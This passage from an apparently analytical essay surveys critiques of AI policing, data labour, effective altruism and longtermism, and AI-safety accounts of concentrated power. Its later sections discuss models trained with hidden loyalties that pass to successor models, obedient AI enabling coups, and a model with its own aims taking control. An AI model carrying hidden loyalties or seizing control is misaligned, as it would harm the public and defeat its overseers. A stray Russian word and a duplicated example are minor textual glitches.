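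Immigration enforcement in the United States raises the same issue on a larger scale. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces on the street and search government databases for a match. They used it in Minnesota in 2026 during a campaign that, by the City of Minneapolis's estimate, led to about 4,000 arrests. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (2026) that Black migrants are both more exposed to such scans and more likely to be misidentified.

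Their evidence for exposure seems stronger than their evidence for error. They cite Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, but it tested programs that guess gender, which is a different task from matching a face to a name. US government tests in 2019 found more false matches for Black and Asian faces in many matching programs, though the gaps were much smaller in the best ones. Neither result shows how often Mobile Fortify is wrong when used on the streets of Minneapolis.

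If engineers removed every racial difference in the app's errors, agents would detain fewer people by mistake. They would also identify undocumented migrants more reliably, and they would still choose whose face to scan. Whether this is an improvement depends on one's view of the deportations.

The system is growing quickly. Congress directed roughly $6 billion to border technology in July 2025. *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that ICE planned to offer a face recognition app to potentially more than a thousand other agencies, and *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (Anderson, 2026) found that some local officers already had it. *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands* (Kimery, 2026) reported that by October ICE had deployed 12 AI applications and was linking data from its separate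 branches.

Predictive policing has also returned at the federal level. An Associated Press investigation in 2025 found that the Border Patrol was using licence-plate readers to pick out drivers. *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* (Cox, 2026) revealed that the Border Patrol's "Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams" also examine people's financial activity and pass tips to local police. In May 2026, officers in Montana stopped Kyle Olson and told him his licence plate was obstructed. He learned about the tip only from a government document he received during his court case. His car did contain marijuana, so the tip was not baseless, but a driver who never goes to court would have no way to discover or challenge such a tip. The case supports the critics' claims about secrecy more than their claims about race.

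Reformers can also point to successes. Obermeyer's team worked with the maker of the hospital program to predict illness as well as cost, which cut the measured bias by 84%. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that judges in New York who followed an algorithm could jail up to 42% fewer defendants before trial without any increase in crime. Both results came from simulations, and the effects in practice have been smaller. Megan Stevenson found that when Kentucky made judges consider risk scores, releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to old habits.

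But the reformers' case doesn't depend on prediction. Chohlas-Wood, who once directed analytics for New York's police, argues in *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (2026) that reforms often stall because they require overworked staff to examine more information. AI could help with that work, for instance by finding unlawful stops in police records. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) defends predictive policing, provided agencies test it and add safeguards. Crime clusters in a few places, and the people who live there are often its victims. In a 2020 Gallup poll, 81% of Black Americans wanted police to spend the same amount of time in their area or more.

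Abolishing a single product may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The LAPD announced a new data-driven framework in the same month that Los Angeles dropped PredPol. The coalition treats this as proof that reform protects the police, but it also shows that a campaign can defeat a program without changing what the police do.

Repairing a system seems most promising when people want what it provides, as patients want health care. It helps much less when people object to the system's purpose, and making the system more accurate may leave them worse off.

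### What "safety" has meant

Some critics trace AI safety's ideas to eugenics. Others don't go that far, but expect the field to repeat a pattern from earlier American reforms. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) draws on *The First Civil Right* (2014), in which the political scientist Naomi Murakawa traces how American liberals helped to build the modern prison system. In the 1940s President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and it spoke of a right to safety from "lawless violence". Murakawa argues that this wording made lawful violence by the state seem acceptable. Reformers set out to make police forces more professional and their procedures more uniform, which gave the state more capacity to imprison people.

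Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, fears that "AI safety" will likewise reduce politics to audits and risk reports while companies keep collecting data and weakening workers. He argues by historical analogy, and audits need not have the same effects as police budgets. British policy offers some support for this fear. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, gave it a joint team with the interior ministry on criminal misuse, and said it would not focus on bias. But ministers dropped the word "safety", apparently because "security" better suited a law-and-order agenda.

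### Race or class

The neighbourhoods that PredPol targeted were poor as well as Black and Latino, so class could also explain the pattern. The sociologists Christopher Muller and Alexander Roehrkasse found in 2022 that class inequality in US prison admissions, measured by education, had grown while inequality between Black and white Americans had shrunk. But they also found that highly educated Black Americans were more likely than less educated white Americans to have had a family member in prison.

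Many structural critics decline to choose between racial and economic explanations. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition uses the term "racial capitalism" for the idea that capitalism has always relied on racial divisions to decide whose land and labour are cheap. Its *Automating Banishment* connects data-driven policing to property development and the displacement of poor residents. LASER, an LAPD policing programme, fits this account because its designers, according to the coalition, proposed targeting areas with more Black residents and areas with fewer homeowners.

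Whether race or class better explains a harm depends on the system. A face-matching program has no data on a person's income, so class does not explain why it makes more mistakes on dark skin. Someone who treats all such harms as economic would have no reason to check the program for bias. Scheduling software that sends staff home without pay harms white and Black shop workers in much the same way, although race may affect who holds those jobs. Someone who treats all such harms as racial may miss allies among the white workers.

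### Data, labour and empire

Isaac, who had worked on the Oakland study, later joined Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and helped extend the argument beyond the United States. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) uses the term "coloniality" for the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. It describes technology companies as modern versions of the metropole, the centre from which an empire governed its periphery. Its examples include Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tested its methods in elections in Nigeria and Kenya before using them in Britain and the United States.

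Their proposals are mild compared with abolition. They want AI researchers to question their own assumptions, learn from the people their systems affect, and build political ties with them. They also warn that dividing the world into centre and periphery can be too simple, because it hides differences of power within both poor and rich countries.

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias told the interviewer Anna D'Alton that "data colonialism" is an emerging social order in which elites seize data as their predecessors seized land and labour. In *Making data colonialism liveable* (2019), they accept that the methods and intensity of dispossession have changed, but argue that the drive to acquire resources is the same. In the *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, they insist that the term is not a metaphor. This responds to Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang, who complained in 2012 that loose talk of "decolonising"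 schools and methods lets people avoid the question of returning land.

The claim goes too far if it covers everyone who uses the internet. Colonisers took land by force, and the inhabitants lost the use of it. When a company copies a Londoner's browsing history, the Londoner still has it and usually gets a service in return. The exchange may be unfair, and few people understand its terms, but capitalism already explains why a company would want the data. *The Decolonial Turn in Data and Technology Research* (Couldry and Mejias, 2022) replies that colonial extraction was always part of capitalism, so the two explanations don't compete. That is a fair point about history, but it makes the theory hard to test, because almost any profitable use of data would then count as colonial.

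The comparison is more useful when it concerns particular places. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao likens companies such as OpenAI to empires because they take other people's work as training data, rely on poorly paid labour abroad, and justify both with a mission to benefit humanity. Hao reported from Kenya and from communities near data centres in South America. One of her most striking figures, for the water a planned Google data centre in Chile would use, was about 1,000 times too high because of a confusion over units. She acknowledged the error after the writer Andy Masley questioned the figure. It does not affect her reporting on labour.

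Billy Perrigo had described the Kenyan work in *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI needed labelled examples of violent and sexual text to train a filter for ChatGPT, and it hired a company called Sama to label them. Under the contracts, OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work, while the labellers in Nairobi took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. The legal minimum wage for a receptionist there was about $1.52 an hour. Sama said that its fee also covered buildings, benefits and managers. The labellers read descriptions of child abuse and torture, and some told Perrigo that the work had left them with lasting psychological harm.

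The pay was ordinary by local standards, and an economist might say that the jobs were better than the alternatives. A critic of colonialism would ask why the alternatives were so poor, and why the company that benefited could leave workers in Nairobi with the psychological damage. Colonial history also helps explain where the work is done. Many Kenyans speak English because Britain ruled Kenya, and many Filipinos, who do similar work, speak it because the United States ruled the Philippines. But Venezuela, which has been independent for two centuries, became a major source of data labellers because its economy collapsed in the 2010s and labour there was cheap.

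The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the problem is colonial, Kenya needs its own AI industry and a larger say in how foreign companies operate. If it is weak bargaining power, the labellers need unions and employers they can sue. Content moderators in Nairobi, who did comparable work for Facebook, have tried the second remedy. They voted to form a union in 2023, and in September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that they could sue Facebook's owner, Meta, in Kenyan courts, rejecting Meta's argument that those courts had no authority over a foreign company.

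## The view that policy should do the most good overall

A donor with a million dollars could support the content moderators' lawsuit in Nairobi, buy mosquito nets for families in Malawi, or pay for research on controlling advanced AI. A structural critic would favor the option that gives more power to people who lack it, while an aggregative consequentialist would favor whichever does the most good in total. The consequentialist's way of choosing explains a good deal of the politics of AI safety.

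### From the drowning child to future generations

The modern form of this view owes much to the philosopher Peter Singer. In a 1972 article, "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", he imagined walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should wade in, even if it muddies their clothes. Singer argued that we have the same duty to help a child dying of hunger thousands of miles away, because we ought to prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance.

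Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, applied similar reasoning to time. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people, he wrote, think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that leaves survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far bigger, because survivors could rebuild and civilisation might then last for millions of years.

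Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian should put reducing the risk of extinction before settling space quickly. He estimated that humanity forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling the nearby galaxies. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would waste only a small part of their potential. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a longer delay than that.

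Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two founders of effective altruism, brought longtermism to a wide audience in *The Precipice* (2020) and *What We Owe the Future* (2022). MacAskill argues that future people matter, that there could be a great many of them, and that we can make their lives better. Besides preventing extinction, he wants to improve the values that later generations inherit, as abolitionists did. Ord also gives reasons to protect the future that don't depend on the total amount of good, such as a duty to past generations to carry on what they began.

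### What the numbers depend on

Suppose a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation:

$$10^{-6} \times 8 \times 10^{9} = 8{,}000$$

In a 2013 article, Bostrom supposed that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes $10^{16}$ future people, and the same policy saves 10 billion lives:

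$$10^{-6} \times 10^{16} = 10^{10}$$

The second answer is more than a million times the first. It depends on the premise that creating extra happy people makes the world better. Many people doubt this, and think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create more. The второй answer also depends on counting a life in the distant future as much as a life today, and on assuming that humanity, having survived the present danger, will not soon die of another. The table changes these premises one at a time.

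| Assumption | Future lives counted | Expected lives saved, including people alive today |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today count | 0 | 8,000 |
| Future people count equally, and the danger then passes | $10^{16}$ | 10 billion |
| Future people count, but 1% less for each year of delay | 1 billion | 9,000 |
| Future people count equally, but a one-in-six risk of extinction returns every century | 6 billion | 14,000 |

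Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. He thinks the risk will fall sharply if humanity gets through this period, and his argument depends on this. The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that the more dangerous we expect later centuries to be, the less there is to gain by surviving this one.

The calculation also treats a tiny chance of an enormous benefit like any other benefit. On the assumptions in the second row, a one-in-a-million chance of securing the long future is worth more than saving five billion people for certain, and a famine that killed a million people would be as bad as a one-in-ten-billion rise in the risk of extinction. Nobody can measure changes that small, so anyone who takes the figures literally could defend almost any policy by claiming that it slightly lowers the risk of extinction.

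### Institutions as instruments

Effective altruists try to compare very different causes on one scale. A common method breaks the value of an extra dollar into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{\% of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{\% of problem solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

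Effective altruists compare problems by how important they are, how easy it is to make progress on them, and how neglected they are. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million, but by only 0.01% in one that has $10 billion. This helps explain why effective altruists funded AI safety when few others did. It also gives them a reason to stay out of crowded political fights, even when the cause is just, unless their money would change the outcome.

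People who hold this view judge capitalism and the state by results. *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, recounts some of his calculations. A financier who gave $50,000 a year for 40 years to a charity that supplies mosquito nets would save about 580 lives, while a doctor in a poor country would save about 300. MacAskill later stopped recommending banking jobs that he thought did direct harm. He also estimated that an Oxford politics student had a one-in-thirty chance of entering Parliament, and that trying had an expected value of £8 million, enough to justify a political career.

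Someone who reasons this way could support breaking up Google if that made AI safer, and oppose it if the smaller companies would take more risks.

### The institutional critique

Critics often object that effective altruists relieve suffering but leave alone the institutions that cause it. Philosophers call this the institutional critique. Srinivasan wrote in 2015 that effective altruism takes an interest in power only to "better align itself with it".

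She granted that the theory allows an effective altruist to support an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good, but she argued that the method fails just when the question becomes political. To calculate the expected value of a revolution, one would need the probability and the value of a world unlike any that has existed. Effective altruists would have to rely on ordinary judgement, like everyone else. She also suspected that people skew such calculations to suit themselves. At a 2015 effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters, much of the discussion concerned existential risk, and the favoured remedy for dangerous AI was to spend more on AI research.

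In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, Berkey (2017) replies that if the evidence suggests a reform would do more good than direct aid, effective altruists should already support it. If the evidence doesn't suggest this, critics have to explain why we should pass over people we could almost certainly help. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Berkey compared the situation to that of a doctor on a battlefield, who should treat the wounded as well as protest against the war. Reform also takes time, so it often helps different people from those who are poor today.

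Berkey adds that people who fund long shots at preventing extinction should also be open to long shots at changing institutions, and he thinks effective altruists mostly are. He suspects that many of their critics favour long shots at changing institutions but would call those at preventing extinction misguided, and he sees no clear principle that justifies treating the two differently.

Gabriel and McElwee (2019), in *Effective altruism, global poverty, and systemic change*, make a similar comparison but judge effective altruists less kindly. Effective altruists have favoured poverty projects with modest but well-proven benefits, while accepting great uncertainty for a huge possible benefit in their work on extinction. Political reforms often fall in between, and Gabriel and McElwee think some of them are probably better bets than the usual aid projects. A $1 million campaign for debt relief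 with a 5% chance of saving 10,000 lives would save 500 lives in expectation, compared with about 290 if the money bought nets at MacAskill's price of $3,400 per life. Since effective altruists accept much lower odds of success elsewhere, Gabriel and McElwee attribute their neglect of such reforms to a misguided wish to stay politically neutral.

Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, blames the movement's working assumptions, particularly that each extra dollar given to a cause achieves less than the one before. In politics, later contributions often achieve more. A union may achieve nothing after signing up 10% of a warehouse's workers, but be able to shut the building once it has 60%. Anyone who measured only the results of the first recruits would conclude that organising was a waste of money.

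The movement has paid some attention to institutions. The *Systemic change* page on its online forum lists work on economic policy, immigration and land use, and notes that attempts to overthrow capitalism are much less common. Some effective altruists dismiss socialist criticism as vague, or as an excuse for affluent people to keep their money. *Charity vs. revolution* (Syme, 2019) defends the socialist argument against both charges.

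### Whether the theory is at fault

In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) thinks better methods won't help. Effective altruists try to judge from no particular standpoint, and she argues that nobody can recognise an injustice that way, because doing so takes knowledge of how it arose and attention to the people who suffer it. Her example is a group that rates animal charities. Six of the eight farmed-animal charities it rated highly in 2019 mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. Crary fears that such work may strengthen the industry, though she accepts that it can reduce the animals' pain.

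Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, also criticises Ord and MacAskill. They rank AI and engineered diseases above climate change because these seem more likely to kill everyone. Crary argues that this ranking makes the deaths climate change is already causing look less urgent, and those deaths fall most heavily on racialised and Indigenous people. She adds that the climate remedies they consider, such as clean energy and agreements to cut emissions, would leave the economic system as it is.

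Most of the faults that the institutional critique describes seem to lie in how the theory is applied. The theory could in principle recommend revolution, so it doesn't force anyone to prefer mosquito nets, and Gabriel and McElwee found the bias using the theory's own terms. Crary herself recommends efforts with a chance of being "more than accidentally effective", which is hard to understand without comparing consequences. A donor who accepts her whole argument would still have to choose, for example, between two unions that both need money.

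But part of the objection is to the theory itself. A consequentialist can weigh the distress of the Nairobi workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI against small benefits to hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. Someone who thinks the company owes those workers fair pay and care will say that it owes them this however many users benefit. Longtermists add trillions of possible future people to those whose benefits can be weighed against such harm. Many longtermists, including MacAskill, accept moral limits on doing harm for the greater good. Those limits don't follow from the weighing of benefits and harms, and Crary thinks longtermists have supplied too few of them.

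### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise the origins of these ideas. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism (the community around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism. The older movements look forward to enhanced humans, superintelligent machines and life in space. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing the article, they trace much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) to the eugenics movement, which tried to "improve" populations by controlling who had children.

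This historical claim is partly right. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Effective altruism, however, comes mainly from Singer's article on famine, in which he asks rich people to treat poor strangers as their equals.

Gebru and Torres also make a claim about ideology, that people in these movements still rank human lives. Bostrom wrote a racist email in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. A 2013 dissertation by Nick Beckstead, a longtermist, is stronger evidence. He argued that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries innovate and produce more. Beckstead gave everyone's welfare equal weight but also counted knock-on effects on the future, so his argument shows that equal weight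 doesn't guarantee equal treatment. In practice, though, effective altruists have sent most of their health donations to poor countries. Transhumanists also usually want enhancement to be voluntary, whereas governments acting on eugenic ideas sterilised people by force. Disability activists reply that even voluntary choices can spread the belief that some lives are worth less.

The claim that these beliefs explain why companies are building AGI is the hardest to support. Some links are real. DeepMind's founders, for example, approached their first major investor through a 2010 conference on the "singularity", a predicted moment of runaway technological progress. But researchers were already aiming at human-level machines in the 1950s, and Meta and Alibaba have obvious commercial reasons to do so now. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is little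 help in predicting who will build AGI, since it covers both people who run AI laboratories and people like Yudkowsky who want to stop them.

Gebru and Torres recommend building narrow systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test properly. That advice doesn't depend on the history of eugenics, and someone worried about extinction could accept it too.

### Safety without longtermism

In 2003, Bostrom considered what follows if we care mainly about people who already exist. Extinction would cut about 40 years from each of some six billion lives, a disaster he put in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it would be very important but would not override everything else. These people might also want technology to advance faster, since a medical breakthrough that arrives after their deaths is no use to them. If policy leaves out future generations, AI safety therefore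 has to compete with other causes, and delaying technology harms people who would have benefited from it.

Reducing extinction risk can still compete well with other priorities even if only people alive today count. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess regulations. Cutting extinction risk by one in a million would save about 340 Americans in expectation, which would be worth about $4.4 billion by that standard. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley made this kind of argument in 2023, and concluded that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes whatever they think about the far future. Other people object to the risk without adding up lives, because they believe no company has the right to endanger people who never agreed to it.

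Some safety advocates think utilitarianism is dangerous. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a 2023 statement on extinction risk signed by many leading researchers. In *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines.

If AIs can feel, a utilitarian must count their pleasure as much as ours. If they also get more pleasure from each unit of energy, and people can copy them in vast numbers, total welfare would be highest if AIs had nearly all resources. Hendrycks cites a paper by Shulman and Bostrom that discusses a compromise in which AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep the rest. Longtermist reasoning supports the same conclusion. If happy AIs could replace $10^{16}$ future people, the deaths of all 8 billion humans would remove less than a millionth of the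 total. Bostrom's 2003 definition of existential risk refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines.

Hendrycks imagines that the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarian employees release AIs anyway because they expect AIs to govern better. He calls this an insider threat. He offers only weak evidence that there are many such people. He lists effective altruists in influential jobs at AI companies, and cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction.

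Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a thread titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, replied that effective altruists worry almost obsessively about human extinction. A utilitarian might also want humans to stay in control because AIs may feel nothing, or may suffer. One commenter objected that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes where it leads, as slave owners would have done. Another criticised his alternative, "Eigenism", in which people give more weight to those they are more closely connected to. On that commenter's reading of the theory's founding paper, the family dog gets about 75% as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined.

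Hendrycks suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the US government could block utilitarians' influence within AI companies. Officials would then have to judge employees' moral philosophy, and employees could keep quiet about it, as he thinks many accelerationists, who welcome AI as humanity's successor, already do. Requiring several colleagues to approve the release of a powerful model would guard against a lone utilitarian, accelerationist or thief without anyone having to investigate their beliefs.

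## How AI safety researchers explain concentrated power

Hendrycks's rogue employee is a small example of a larger worry in AI safety. Rulers have always needed other people to fight, work and pay taxes, and those people could refuse. Several safety researchers think AI could end that dependence. Srinivasan's 2015 complaint that effective altruists took little interest in power was largely fair at the time, but it fits AI safety poorly now. By 2025, three groups of researchers had published detailed accounts of how a few people could come to control a society, or how people could lose control of it entirely. All three groups worry about concentrated power, which Bostrom had treated as part of the solution in an influential earlier argument.

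### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that the urn contains at least one black ball. He leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

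Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, that means more than 8,000 people who might each destroy a city. The police would have to stop them all in advance, so he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would analyze the recordings and alert an officer to anything suspicious. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

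Other technologies that could devastate civilization would tempt governments to use them, such as a weapon that gives victory to whoever strikes first. To guard against these, Bostrom thinks the world would need an authority that could overrule any state, which in theory could be a single dominant superpower.

Bostrom accepts much of the objection that such powers invite tyranny. He grants that surveillance could protect despots from revolt, and that a corrupted world government might never let anyone try an alternative. He replies that designers could require several independent parties to agree before anyone uses the recordings. He adds that a system built carefully in calm times might be less oppressive than one built by a frightened government after a disaster. He does not conclude whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

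Two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum criticise Bostrom's argument. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* points out that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and questions whether technological development must continue. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes giving states more power, but a commenter replied that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a particular kind of invention appears. The commenter is right, but Bostrom also warns that the system would take years to build and that the danger might come with only days of warning. His argument therefore gives governments a reason to start building before such an invention appears.

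He also expects that after losing a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He does not discuss who these innocent people would be. Los Angeles's LASER programme disproportionately targeted Black people, which suggests that some groups would be jailed more often than others.

### Seizing power without soldiers

Bostrom fears that too many people will hold destructive power, while Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), fear that too few will. A coup normally needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners had tanks in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

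Suppose a plot needs twenty commanders, each has a 90% chance of obeying, and a single refusal would ruin it. If the commanders decide independently, the chance of success is

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

If a coup needs twenty officers to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all twenty obey is $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. If obedient AI systems replace eighteen of the officers, the chance rises to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. Real officers watch one another before choosing a side, so their decisions are not independent, but the example shows how much protection a society gets from people who might refuse orders.

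People plotting to seize power with AI need systems that will obey them, and Davidson and colleagues describe how that could happen. A head of state could openly order that military and government AI systems be made loyal to the leader rather than to the law. A company executive could secretly train a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later buys. Because developers use AI to build new AI, that model might pass its hidden loyalty on to its successors. A small group could also gain power by keeping the most capable systems to itself and using them for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

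This assumes that AI will be able to do most of the work of soldiers and officials, and that it will do what the plotters trained it to do. Exclusive access also requires one group to be well ahead. The leading companies are currently close together, but a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI speeds up its own development.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to check models for hidden loyalties and train them to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. They also want several independent parties to have access to the strongest systems, so that no single group can use them against the rest. These familiar checks and balances would restrain the people who run AI companies without changing who owns the companies.

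In the podcast episode AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), host Daniel Filan asked Davidson about the likelihood of such coups and the downsides of law-following AI. Nobody has observed an AI-enabled coup, so estimates of likelihood depend on judgement. One downside of law-following AI is that a would-be dictator may have the law on their side. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without parliament's approval. An AI that simply followed the law would have followed those laws too, whereas a human soldier can refuse an order that is legal but wrong.

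LessWrong readers debated whether a human takeover would be less bad than an AI takeover. One commenter pointed out that a successful coup would at least be evidence that AI does what people tell it. But the plotters could not easily use other people to supervise the AI, because they would be trying to exclude those people from power. A model with its own aims could then take control. If so, preventing coups is partly the same work as keeping AI under human control.

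Hadshar has since argued that slower processes, such as rising inequality and declining public understanding of events, could do as much harm as a deliberate power grab. Her follow-up article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, illustrates the risk with an invented company, Apex AI, whose systems match human scientists at AI research in 2029.

### Losing influence without a coup

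*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without anyone planning it. People influence institutions explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions need them. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending is about 70%. A government that ruins its people loses taxpayers and soldiers. The paper suggests that implicit influence may matter more, and that we overlook it because we have never lived without it.

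In AI safety researchers' account, a company that lets AI make its decisions overtakes competitors that wait for human approval, and the competitors copy it or fail. As AI replaces workers, people have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what people want. Governments face similar pressure from rivals, and as they automate their police and armies, fewer people are left who could refuse an order. In culture, ideas that badly harm their believers have tended to die out because they needed living people to spread them, but AI could spread such ideas by itself.

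In the milder version of this future, people stay comfortable but decide very little. In the severe version, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when governments try to correct the economy, they can move the problem elsewhere. For example, if a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can eat, but the government they rely on for that income no longer depends on them.

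Kulveit and colleagues assume that AI will become better and cheaper than people at almost all work, and that anyone who holds back from using it will lose out to competitors. Even if every system followed its instructions, the economy as a whole could stop serving people. They therefore want more than technical safety work. They suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI income, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They regard limits on AI as stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the harder companies will try to evade it. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

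In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that their scenario contains feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. He thinks they describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. He compares public reactions to AI with a bank run, in which a false rumour can ruin a sound bank because customers act on it. Similarly, people who expect to lose their jobs may change politics before the jobs disappear. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

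Local campaigns have helped to block or stall dozens of American data centres, which gives Jedlička's objection some support. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape opinion and AI-equipped states to break up protests before they spread. However, states would gain these powers late in the process, while Jedlička expects conflict early, when people can still strike and vote governments out. His criticism therefore weakens the claim that disempowerment is the default outcome more than the claim that people could not reverse it.

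*The Chancellor Trap* (2026), a comparison of countries, is the nearest thing to an empirical test so far. It found that countries with more government services online were less likely to have any AI incident on the public record. It interprets this as a sign that efficient administration can hide AI's failures from the public. But efficient administrations may also have fewer failures, and the correlation can't separate the two explanations. It also doesn't show whether those governments need their citizens any less.

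### Living off AI as rulers live off oil

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) look for evidence in what political scientists call rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from sources other than their people, such as oil. Most governments build schools and roads partly because educated, productive citizens pay more tax. A government with enough oil needs only the workers who extract it and get it to the ports. Drago and Laine think AI could create a stronger version of this "resource curse", because AI would not run out and could replace those workers too.

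Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to rely on AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

Oil states vary more than the word "curse" suggests. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's generosity to its rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but expect AI-powered surveillance and drones to remove that fear.

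Norway avoided the resource curse because it was a stable democracy before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that fairly democratic countries escaped the political damage that oil discoveries usually cause. This suggests that the richest democracies might cope with AI income too, although Norway still needed its citizens as workers and soldiers.

Some critics, including a commenter on the LessWrong page for *The Intelligence Curse*, doubt that the resource curse exists. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that this changed around 1980, after many governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. If they are right, oil strengthens rulers when the state collects the money. Private companies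 collect most AI income today, so the comparison with oil depends heavily on who owns AI and how much governments tax it.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI and urges governments to act before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. It overstates the comparison with oil by claiming that most Saudis and Omanis live in "abject poverty". Its case for acting early is stronger, but the tax would also make governments more dependent on income from AI, the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

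Drago and Laine prefer to spread AI widely. They compare it with the shift from bronze weapons, which only a small chariot-riding elite could afford, to iron ones, which could equip whole armies. They want tools that people and small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge, so that human work stays valuable for longer. They also want governments to fund defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a disaster would create pressure to centralise control. They call Bostrom's surveillance scheme "double-Orwellian" and treat it as a proposal, though Bostrom did not go as far as proposing it.

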